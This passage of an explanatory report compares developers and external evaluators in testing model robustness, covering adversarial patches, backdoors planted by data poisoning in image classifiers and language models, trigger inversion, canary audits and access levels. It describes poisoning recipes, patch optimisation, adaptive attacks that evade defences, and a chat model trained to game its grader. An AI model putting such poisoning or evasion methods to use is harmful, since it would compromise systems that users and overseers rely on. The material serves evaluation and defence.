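# Who should test a model's robustness: the developer before release or an external evaluator without the trigger or patch data

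## Who tests a model for robustness, and what each party holds

A machine-learning model can score well on ordinary test data and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. A robustness evaluation tests how a model behaves on such inputs. Developers, the organisations that train models, run these tests before release. Outsiders such as auditors, government institutes, customers and academics run them too. The developer has the training data, the code for any defences and a record of earlier tests. Outsiders have less, and some have only the finished model or a web page for typing questions to it.

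Testing matters because robustness can rarely be proven. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, and that engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Certificates, mathematical guarantees against attacks within a stated limit, cover some narrow cases. Otherwise, confidence in a model depends on who tried to break it and what they had to work with.

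### A stop sign and two kinds of sticker

A traffic-sign classifier takes a camera image of a road sign and outputs a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". In 2017 two groups of researchers got such classifiers to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by sticking something on it, but their methods were quite different.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two normally trained classifiers that labelled 91% and 95.7% of ordinary test images correctly. They searched for a pattern that, when added to a road sign, would push the output towards "Speed Limit 45". The search used the model's gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. A pattern that works on one photograph may fail from two metres further back, so they searched over many images of the sign at once,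 with varying distance, angle and lighting. They also confined the pattern to the surface of the sign and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers resemble graffiti. With the stickers on the sign, the target classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in 100% of the lab images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

A sign altered like this is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong but a person still reads it correctly. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, computed from a model, that causes errors when someone places it in an image or scene.

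Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor, also called a trojan, in a network that classifies traffic signs. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular feature, called the trigger, is present in the input. The researchers pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in training images of stop signs, relabelled these images as speed-limit signs and trained the network on them together with the ordinary images. The network classified ordinary signs normally but labelled stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Planting a backdoor through the training data is one form of data poisoning.

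Each attack comes with a threat model, a statement of what the assumed attacker wants, knows and may change. Calling a model "robust" means little without naming the threat model. Eykholt and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the classifier completely and can alter roadside objects but has no control over the car. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the trainer, who may do anything during training but whose model must then pass the customer's accuracy check on images the trainer has never seen. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A patch attack requires control over only the input.

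### A chatbot with a secret phrase

The same two attacks exist for language models. Instead of a patch, an attacker adds a computed string of text to a request, which gets the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. A secret phrase takes the place of the Post-it note.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document held a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but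 worked at every model size with 250. The backdoored models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In a further experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger phrase followed. As with the stop sign, a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees the model behave correctly, while someone who knows it can get an answer to a harmful request.

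### What the scores measure

Three figures recur in the literature on these attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that the model handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still handles correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate counts from the attacker's side:

attack success rate = attacked inputs that give the attacker's intended result ÷ all attacked inputs

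In their paper on *DeBackdoor*, a method for finding backdoors, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class when calculating an attack's success rate, while others include them. Two evaluators can therefore report slightly different rates for the same attack.

The traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues show why all three figures are needed. Their backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried the yellow square sticker. They trained another version to give a random wrong label whenever the square appeared, and its robust accuracy under that attack was 1.3%. The network without a backdoor still classified 82.0% of the same stickered signs correctly, so the sticker itself,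 which covers part of the sign, lowers accuracy by about eight points, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop.

An evaluator who measures only clean accuracy sees 89.3% against 90.0% and has no reason to suspect an attack. Attack success and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%, because the model can misread a stickered stop sign as a warning sign when the attacker wanted a different error.

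### The evaluators and their access

The developer tests first and knows most. In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) describe a developer who designs the model, a separate evaluator who checks it and an operator who uses it. The evaluator is often a government team or an independent body. They argue that the developer's own assessment should not replace the evaluator's, because the developer has a strong motive to meet whatever criteria the evaluator sets. They also say the evaluator should have test data that the developer must not see.

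Evaluators outside the company fall into roughly three groups. An auditor hired by the developer sees what the contract allows. A government institute has a public task, but it may also depend on the developer's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. A buyer or independent researcher has a downloaded model or a public interface, and perhaps no contact with the developer.

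Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort what an evaluator may get into four kinds of access:

- **Black-box access:** the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, nothing more. This allows standard test sets, attacks written by hand, automated trial and error, and attacks borrowed from other models.
- **Grey-box access:** black-box access plus some internals, such as the probabilities behind an output. At the generous end the evaluator can run any computation on the model, gradients included, without being able to copy it.
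- **White-box access:** full access to weights (the numbers that training sets), activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input) and architecture.
- **Outside-the-box access:** material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, and an evaluator can have all of a model's weights without any of its training documents. NIST counts knowledge of the training data as part of a white-box attack, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically excludes the training data. This difference matters a lot for backdoors because the poisoned examples are in the training data, so an auditor who is promised "white-box access" would do well to ask whether it includes that data.

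The table gives the usual holdings. Individual contracts can be more generous.

| Evaluator | Trigger or patch inputs | Training data | Weights | Defence code | Earlier test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own patches; a trigger only if it planted one | Yes, except for parts bought in or inherited | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor hired by the developer | Its own attacks, plus any the developer shares | Rarely | Rarely; mostly an interface | Rarely | Often a summary |
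| Government institute | Its own attacks and unseen test data | Rarely | Rarely; mostly an interface | By agreement | By agreement |
| Buyer or researcher with a downloaded model | Patches it computes itself; no trigger | Usually not | Yes, unless the file is sealed | Only if published | Only if published |
| Buyer or researcher with a public interface | Patches borrowed from other models or found by trial; no trigger | No | No | No | Only if published |

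The "rarely" entries reflect practice more than technical limits. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) found that outside assessors of general-purpose models mostly get black-box access. This is starting to change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "auditing" for third-party work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. In March 2026, the research organisation METR worked inside Anthropic with employee-like access, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first assessment of its type. METR examined the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

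An evaluator can download a model and still lack white-box access. Popovic and colleagues describe a company that gets a traffic-sign model from a supplier as a sealed program and wants to check it before putting it into a car. They call this company "the developer" because it builds the larger system, but here it is the buyer. It has one copy of the model, a few clean sample images, no training data and no other models for comparison. It can run the program on any image and see the output.

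### Why a missing patch and a missing trigger are different problems

External evaluators usually lack the developer's patches as well as any trigger. The patches they can replace. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave the recipe, which comes down to one line:

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is the patch and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. A is the operation that pastes the patch into an image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. The procedure starts from some pattern, then repeatedly pastes it into many images in different positions, measures the model's score for the wanted label, and uses the gradients to adjust the pattern. The resulting patch changed a classifier's output from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with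 99% confidence.

An external evaluator without the developer's patch can make one using gradients, ordinary images and computing time, none of which is secret. The new patch will probably look different from the developer's, but for most purposes this doesn't matter, because the weakness is in the model and any pattern that exploits it will reveal it.

Testing is harder without gradients, though the tester can compute a patch on another model and hope that it carries over. Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a phone app they had not designed it for, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall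 success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers, although the attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars.

This may be partly because these cars store a detected sign until they pass it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work every time the car tries to detect it. A borrowed patch that fails is weak evidence of robustness, because the failure could mean that the model resists patches, that the patch suits a different model, or that the rest of the car made up for the model's mistake.

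An evaluator needs the original patch only to determine how dangerous a particular sticker is on a particular sign. *AdvScene* (2026) studies this case, in which an attacker computes a patch once and fixes it to an object, and an evaluator measures how well it works as distance, viewpoint and surroundings change.

Gu and colleagues note that someone who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger freely, while a sticker attack on an honest network has to use a pattern the network happens to be weak against. They tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, and each worked more than 90% of the time. Like a password, the flower was an arbitrary choice that doesn't follow from anything about road signs or honest networks.

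The finished model contains traces of its trigger, since something in the weights has to respond to it. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that fired only when the backdoor sticker was in the image. But they found these neurons by comparing the network's responses to images with and without the sticker, so an evaluator who doesn't have the sticker couldn't make the same comparison.

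An evaluator without the trigger can attempt trigger inversion, which means working backwards from the model to an input that sets off the backdoor. The evaluator must first guess what kind of trigger it might be, such as a small patch or a colour filter over the whole picture. Inputs similar to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tested their chatbots with phrases that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. Casper and colleagues count backdoors among the failures that black-box methods do not reliably detect.

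The two problems overlap when a search for a trigger turns up a patch, a pattern that fools the model although nobody planted it. Popovic and colleagues treat any pattern with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. That seems right to me for a buyer deciding whether to put the model in a car, who has to worry about both attackers and saboteurs. But finding such a pattern does not settle whether somebody tampered with the model.

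### When the developer has the trigger

It is easy to assume that the developer, who has everything else, also has the trigger. That depends on how the backdoor got there.

Sometimes the developer planted the backdoor as a test. Souly and colleagues chose the trigger and wrote the poisoned documents, so they could measure exactly how often the backdoor fired. A company can do the same with a spare copy of its model to find out whether its detection methods work. The company knows the trigger and has no reason to hide it. It can give the trigger to an auditor or withhold it to see whether the auditor finds it.

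Souly and colleagues, however, wanted to imitate a developer whose training data has been poisoned without its knowledge. Models learn from public web text, which strangers can edit, and from examples written by outside contractors. Such a developer does not know the trigger and may not even know that one exists. Its advantage over an outsider is that it has the training data, which contains the trigger somewhere among billions of words.

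A developer who builds on somebody else's model can lose even that advantage. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign network on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network derived from one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The customer would have had all the Swedish training images, but none of them would have contained the trigger.

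In the remaining case, the developer planted the backdoor and is hiding it, like the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*. The customer in that threat model accepts a network if it reaches an agreed accuracy on held-out images, and the backdoored network does. More internal testing would not help the customer, because the developer knows the trigger and can leave it out of the tests.

The developer has the trigger if it planted the backdoor itself, whether to run a test or to cause harm, but not if a stranger planted it. An external evaluator who receives only the finished model may not be able to tell who planted it, because the same poisoned examples can produce the same weights no matter who added them to the training data.

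## What a developer can test with the trigger, the patch or the training data

A developer that planted a backdoor as a test can use the trigger and count how often the backdoor works. It can also compute patches on its own model, search its training data for poisoned examples, or add altered examples to the data and retrain. An outsider with a downloaded model can compute patches too, but rarely has the trigger, training data or control over training that the other three tests need.

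### Switching on a known backdoor

To test a known trigger, the developer takes inputs that were not in the training data and adds the trigger to a copy of each. The developer measures clean accuracy on the originals and the attack success rate on the copies. The developer also needs a third set, with something that resembles the trigger added instead, to tell whether the model is responding to the trigger itself or to anything unusual.

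In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available chat model, to answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. They then gave it ten conversational questions in several versions: with Michael, with other names from the training data, with names absent from the training data, and with no name. Testing other names matters because the model might have learned to answer in German whenever a prompt contained any name. They used a language classifier to count the German answers. In one version of the model, 72.0% of the answers to prompts with Michael were in German, and none of the others were.

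The result also depends on which inputs get the trigger. Clarke and colleagues planted a second backdoor in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white square in the bottom right corner, all labelled 7. In one version of this network, the square made the network read nearly every test digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but only 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. A tester who used only the higher digits would conclude that the backdoor barely works, so it makes sense to report the success rate separately for each class of input.

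The effect of a prompt that only resembles the trigger is harder to predict. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B partly on examples of an assistant gaming the criterion used to grade it. These examples included a system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the user's message) that called for this behaviour. The researchers then gave the trained model unrelated questions, and a judge model rated 15.7% of its answers as misaligned (at odds with what people want from the model) under the system prompt from training, 9.5% under a similar prompt that was absent from training and 4.5% under an ordinary one. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that phrases resembling their trigger mostly had no effect. A developer with only a rough record of the trigger may therefore measure anywhere from most of the backdoor's effect to none of it.

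A backdoor can also disappear during training, so the developer has to test the version it will release. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, another small chat model, in most runs the German answers appeared and then vanished in later passes through the data.

Even a careful test of this kind covers only one backdoor that the developer already knows about, so it is most useful for checking tools meant to find or remove backdoors.

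### Computing patches on the model itself

To make a patch, the developer starts with its own model, some ordinary images and a label that an attacker might want, then follows the method of Brown and colleagues. In each round, the developer measures the loss, a number that falls as the model's output moves towards the wanted label, and adjusts the patch to reduce it. To make one patch work on several models, the developer adds up their losses, as Pintor, Angioni and colleagues did in *ImageNet-Patch* (2022).

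Pintor and colleagues made their patches using 20 sample images and 5,000 rounds of optimization. The patches measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture, and were rotated by up to 22.5 degrees. The tester then pastes the finished patch into new images at new positions and angles, and records robust accuracy and attack success. A patch of random pixels is a good control because any patch lowers accuracy somewhat by covering part of the picture.

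A low attack success rate may only mean that the tester's patch is poor. Optimising a patch takes a lot of computing and needs careful settings, and Pintor and colleagues warn that bad settings can make an evaluation misleading. Testers can reduce this risk by trying several attacks and starting patterns before concluding that the model is robust.

If the product includes a defence against patches, the attack needs to be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of that defence. The developer is in the best position to build such an attack because it has the defence code. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences for models that find people in pictures. One of them, LGS, finds areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them. An attacker who knows this can add a loss term that penalises sharp differences,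 which produces a smooth patch that LGS misses.

Adaptive attacks bypassed many of the defences, but the PAD defence held up well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients difficult to compute. The result is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker may find a way around this difficulty that the testers did not.

The other weak point is the step from a digital image to a printed object. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that covers small parts of an image. The attack changed the model's answer on 99% of digital images, but on only 46% after the researchers photographed the altered images. They took every photograph from 20 centimetres with no tilt, which is close to the easiest physical setup for the attack.

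Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and photographed them at distances of up to nine metres, in different light and from different angles. The patches became less effective with distance. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, did worse than many others on the photographs because it tended to mistake people for patches.

A developer who tests only on digital images may overestimate both the danger of a patch and the defence against it. Random rotations and size changes during the digital test help, but they can hide whether a patch works on the plain image at all. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) therefore reports success on the plain image and success under random changes separately.

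### Ready-made patches and the cost of transfer

In 2022, Pintor and colleagues published a ready-made set of patches for testers who lack the gradients or computing time to compute their own. They used three image classifiers together to compute ten patches, each aimed at a different label, such as "banana" or "typewriter keyboard". They then pasted each patch into the same 5,000 images, producing 50,000 test images. A tester runs these images through a model and counts the answers. The researchers tested 127 models this way, and the table shows seven of them.

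| Model | Used to compute the patches | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| A ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

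The attack succeeded 26% to 61% of the time on the models that the researchers used to compute the patches, and 2% to 11% of the time on the three ordinary models outside that group. Those three may well be as vulnerable as the others to patches computed on them directly, which the test did not measure.

The last row shows why a tester should also look at robust accuracy. The patches almost never produced the attacker's label, but the model still lost more than 15 points of accuracy. Pintor and colleagues describe the procedure as an approximate first check and say that attacking the model directly is more accurate.

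Newer and larger sets include one that Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, with 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. They built it with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors, so a tester whose product uses one of those detectors gets patches computed on it. Against any other detector, the patches work only if they transfer, as with the 2022 set. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a paper on defending against unfamiliar patches, notes that public benchmark sets remain limited and that several research groups have made their own.

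Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much less often attacks succeed when they are developed on a different detector from the one they target. They trained 60 detectors that classify a face picture as real or manipulated, then used two attack methods to make manipulated pictures pass as real. Both methods make small changes across the whole image, whereas a patch alters one area. With full access to the target detector, both succeeded more than 99% of the time. When the researchers computed the changes on one detector and tried them on another, the two methods' success rates averaged 7.21% and 19.52%.

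They then pooled the attacks, checking for each picture whether a change computed on any other detector worked against the target. They left out detectors that had the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. The average success rate rose to 64.48%. This is an upper limit for that pool, because a real attacker would need some feedback from the target to know which version to use. Even so, detectors that looked fairly safe against an attack computed on one other detector were vulnerable to the pool.

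Transfer works best between models that share an architecture or pretraining (the general training that comes before the specific task). Mamede and colleagues found that a shared architecture raised the success rate of one of two methods by 22 percentage points, and shared pretraining raised that of the other by 21.

Results for driving fit this. *Beyond Crash* (2026) computed a patch on one driving model and tested it on another that had different inner layers but used the same type of network to process images. The patch worked about as well as when the attacker knew the second model's weights. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches for the edges of traffic signs on four recognition networks. Patches that had fooled one network fooled another up to 74.0% of the time, but patches computed on three of the networks had limited effect on the fourth, which had a different design.

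A tester who must borrow patches should take them from many models, including some built from the same public model as the target. A developer doesn't need to borrow patches because it can make them using its own model's gradients.

### Searching the training data for poison

If the developer knows the trigger, it can search the training text for the phrase or the training images for the sticker and list the examples to remove. If it doesn't, it can have people, filters or another model check the examples and flag suspicious ones for removal. It can also train a spare model on a batch from a doubtful source and judge the batch by how that model behaves.

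Inspecting the training data can work when the poison is visible. A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign is obviously wrong, and anyone who reads a document that breaks off into gibberish will notice. The difficulty in those cases is finding a few bad examples among millions of good ones.

In the German backdoor of Clarke and colleagues, by contrast, no single training example looks wrong. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contain no German. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists. This second copy never answered in German, even to Michael.

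Next, the researchers generated clean examples by having the original model, without the German instruction, continue 100,000 similar lists for users with other names or no name. They mixed these with the same 5,000 poisoned lists and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, which answered users named Michael in German 72.0% of the time.

Longer training was not the cause. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0% German.

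The network that reads digits behaved similarly. When the researchers trained it on the poison data alone, its backdoor worked on only 9.8% of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the trigger square, raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled higher digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so training can link German to either of them. It tends to link German to the task, because the task makes up much more of the example and the link requires a smaller change to the model. Ordinary conversation contains no number lists, so the German never appears there. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, so only the name Michael distinguishes the poisoned examples.

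They put this into a small regression model. The share L of the trait that appears in conversations with Michael is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task (a) or to the name (c). With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives:

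- no clean examples: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03
- 100,000 closely matching clean examples: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

These values are close to the measured 0% and 72.0%, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the match is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison can work alone, as they did with Gemma-3-4b-it at about 50,000 examples and above.

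A developer would not catch this by reading the batch, because the examples reveal nothing, or by training a spare model on the batch alone, because that model behaves normally. Even with the training data, the developer would have to test a model trained on the full mixture and include the trigger, the name Michael, in the prompts, because the rate for other names stayed at 0%.

The finding held only when the clean data resembled the poison. When the researchers used general instructions in place of the clean number lists, the German disappeared. Qwen3-8B also needed about 500 poisoned examples, however much clean data there was. The language experiments used two small models and poison the researchers made themselves, and none of the experiments covered pretraining.

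The results suggest looking for a name, template or tag that appears only in the data from one source. In nine versions of the German experiment, removing the names from all examples brought the rate to 0%. Clarke and colleagues propose standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this as a defence.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

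### Planting canaries and retraining

A developer can also put altered examples into the training data and see how the model handles them. Researchers call such examples canaries, a term from tests of whether a model leaks private training data. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses them to look for where a model that should resist small pixel changes is unusually weak.

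They first train a reference model on the unaltered data. For each training image they note the wrong class with the highest score, called the runner-up. The margin m(x) is the score of the true class minus the score of the runner-up, so a small margin means that the model nearly chose the wrong one. The selection score is

s(x) = m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

Here ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, and ‖∇m(x)‖₁ is the sum of the margin's sensitivities to each pixel. The score estimates the margin that would remain if the attacker changed every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. If the margin is 2, the sensitivities add up to 100 and ε is 8/255 (about 0.031), the score is 2 − 3.1 = −1.1. A negative score means the attacker can probably change the model's answer.

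The images with the lowest scores become canaries. Their pixels stay the same, but the runner-up replaces the true label. An image of a cat might now carry the label "dog", and no correctly labelled copy remains in the data. The researchers then train the model again from the altered data and measure three things:

- **Initially flipped rate:** the share of canaries to which the model gives the false label, which shows how many it learned.
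- **Conditional targeted recovery:** among those, the share for which an attack within ε brings back the true label.
- **Recovery radius:** the smallest change that brings it back.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. When 1% of the training images are canaries, 500 images get a false label. The table compares three kinds of adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked versions of its training images.

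| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success rate | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

With Madry training, the model learned 337 of the 500 false labels, and the attack restored the true label for 307 of them. An attack of the same size on correctly classified test images succeeded 36.82% of the time. Half the permitted change was enough to restore the true label for 61.13% of the 337.

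Jung and Szyller also audited models that come with certificates, including one that used randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it. A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same for any change to the input smaller than the certified radius. The mean radius was 0.449 for regular examples and 0.061 for canaries. The attack never restored the true label within a canary's certified radius, so it violated no certificate, but the audit showed that the guarantees are much weaker for some images than the average suggests.

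The audit takes a developer little time. Scoring the training images took 26 seconds, and attacking 500 canaries took 36 seconds. The extra training run for the reference model took about an hour and twenty minutes with the Madry method. An external evaluator would need the training data, the training code and permission to retrain to run it.

### Do canaries reveal a weakness in ordinary inputs?

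The 36.82% and 91.10% figures measure different things, so the gap between them is less alarming than it looks. The ordinary attack changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and recovery does the reverse. The mislabelled cat still looks like a cat, and the model has learned what cats look like from thousands of other training images, so a small perturbation unsurprisingly restores the correct answer.

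Jung and Szyller ran a control that supports this reading. They matched each canary with an ordinary, correctly labeled training image of the same class and a similar selection score. The model gave the runner-up label to 119 of these 500 images. The same attack restored the true label for 118 of the 119, and needed smaller changes than it did for the canaries. High recovery therefore doesn't depend on the false labels. It also doesn't depend much on the selection score. When they picked both the images and the false labels at random, the model learned only 15 of 500 canaries, but the attack recovered 12 of those 15.

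Another experiment makes the figure harder to interpret. When canaries were repeated in the training data, the model learned more of the false labels, but the attack recovered the true labels for a smaller share of them. With one copy of each canary, the model learned 25.0% of the false labels and the attack recovered the true labels for 65.60% of those. With ten copies, the figures were 60.2% and 35.88%.

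The table shows a similar pattern across training methods. TRADES learned the most canaries and had the lowest recovery, at 64.29%. The low recovery may only mean that TRADES learned the false labels more firmly, but a developer might read it as a sign that TRADES is the most robust of the three, even though it has the lowest robust accuracy.

The canaries reveal a real weakness in the model. If a small change to a training image turns the model's answer from "dog" to "cat", undoing that change turns it back to "dog". So there is a picture close to the original training image that the model gets right and that an attacker could easily push to the wrong answer. The control images show that such pictures exist without any tampering. Jung and Szyller see the false labels as a way to make these failures appear more often so that a tester can study them.

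But 91.10% is not the rate at which an attacker would succeed on ordinary inputs, and Jung and Szyller write that the audit does not support conclusions about an average sample. The audited model also differs slightly from the one the developer would otherwise release, since it learned 337 wrong answers and its clean accuracy was 81.16%, compared with 84.22% without canaries.

A developer who wants to test the worst ordinary cases could use the selection score without the false labels. The developer would rank correctly classified held-out images by score, attack those with the lowest scores and report how many fail. This gives a failure rate for real inputs on the real model without retraining.

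### Attacks that nobody has tried

In each of these tests, the developer has to choose what to look for. It can activate the triggers it knows, compute patches with the methods it has, search for the kinds of poison it can imagine and attack canaries with one type of pixel change. Good results are weak evidence about other attacks. For example, the training of the ResNet-50 in the table of ready-made patches covered small pixel changes, but the model still lost more than 15 points of accuracy to patches.

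An experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows that testing on known attacks can reveal little about unknown ones. They retrained three patch defences, including SAC and Adyolo, on their large set of patches, then measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how reliably the protected detector finds people.

On five types of patch from the training set, SAC averaged 73.9 and Adyolo 74.2, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one over the other. On AdvCloak, a type of patch that was not in the training set, SAC scored 71.3 and Adyolo 22.4.

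## Proving a model robust and checking the proof

To call a model secure, a developer would have to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this a negative goal. An auditor can refute the claim with a single working attack.

In symbols, where f is the model, x an input and y its correct label:

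- **Developer's claim:** for every permitted change δ, f(x + δ) = y
- **Auditor's refutation:** for at least one permitted change δ, f(x + δ) ≠ y

A refutation is also easy to check, no matter how the auditor found it. The auditor hands over the altered picture, the developer runs it through the model, and both see the wrong answer.

A failed attempt proves much less, because the auditor may have run out of time or used the wrong attack, or the defence may only have made the gradients hard to use, as PAD seems to. Carlini and colleagues describe attackers getting around this by querying the model for labels or changing the loss function. They note that other researchers quickly broke most of the defences published up to then.

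The threat model determines what counts as a refutation. If a developer claims robustness to stickers covering up to 2.4% of the picture, an auditor who fools the model with a sticker over half the sign has learned something useful but hasn't refuted the claim. A developer who names no threat model has claimed either too little to test or so much that an auditor could refute the claim by replacing the stop sign with a real speed-limit sign.

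### What a run of failed attacks shows

Suppose an auditor puts stickers with random patterns at random places on randomly chosen signs, and n attempts in a row fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 failures, the auditor can put the success rate below about 3%, and after 1,000, below about 0.3%.

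The attempts have to be independent. A thousand video frames of one sticker on one sign are closer to a single attempt than to a thousand.

The bound also holds only for attacks sampled the way the tester sampled them, and a real attacker computes a pattern instead of choosing one at random. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone searching deliberately may find one quickly. The 3/n rule therefore suits accidents such as mud or snow on a sign, provided that the test conditions resemble those on the road, but it is of little use for estimating the risk of sabotage.

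### Empirical and certified claims

Many robustness claims are weaker than "no attack works". A developer might report 51% robust accuracy under a particular attack, roughly the figure for the Madry-trained model in the canary audit. Jung and Szyller point out that a single adversarial example can't refute this kind of empirical claim. The model already fails on 49% of the test images, so one more failure is consistent with the reported figure.

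An auditor can challenge a developer's reported robust accuracy of 51% by repeating the test and getting a different result, or by running a stronger attack within the same limits. If the stronger attack lowers robust accuracy to 40%, the developer's measurement was still correct, but anyone who took 51% as the model's resistance to attacks in general was misled.

A robustness certificate applies to a particular input, and one counterexample within the certified limit refutes it. The counterexample also reveals an error in the proof, the code or the arithmetic, which casts doubt on other certificates produced the same way.

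Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and that also have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy under any attack in the threat model.

### The certificate of randomised smoothing

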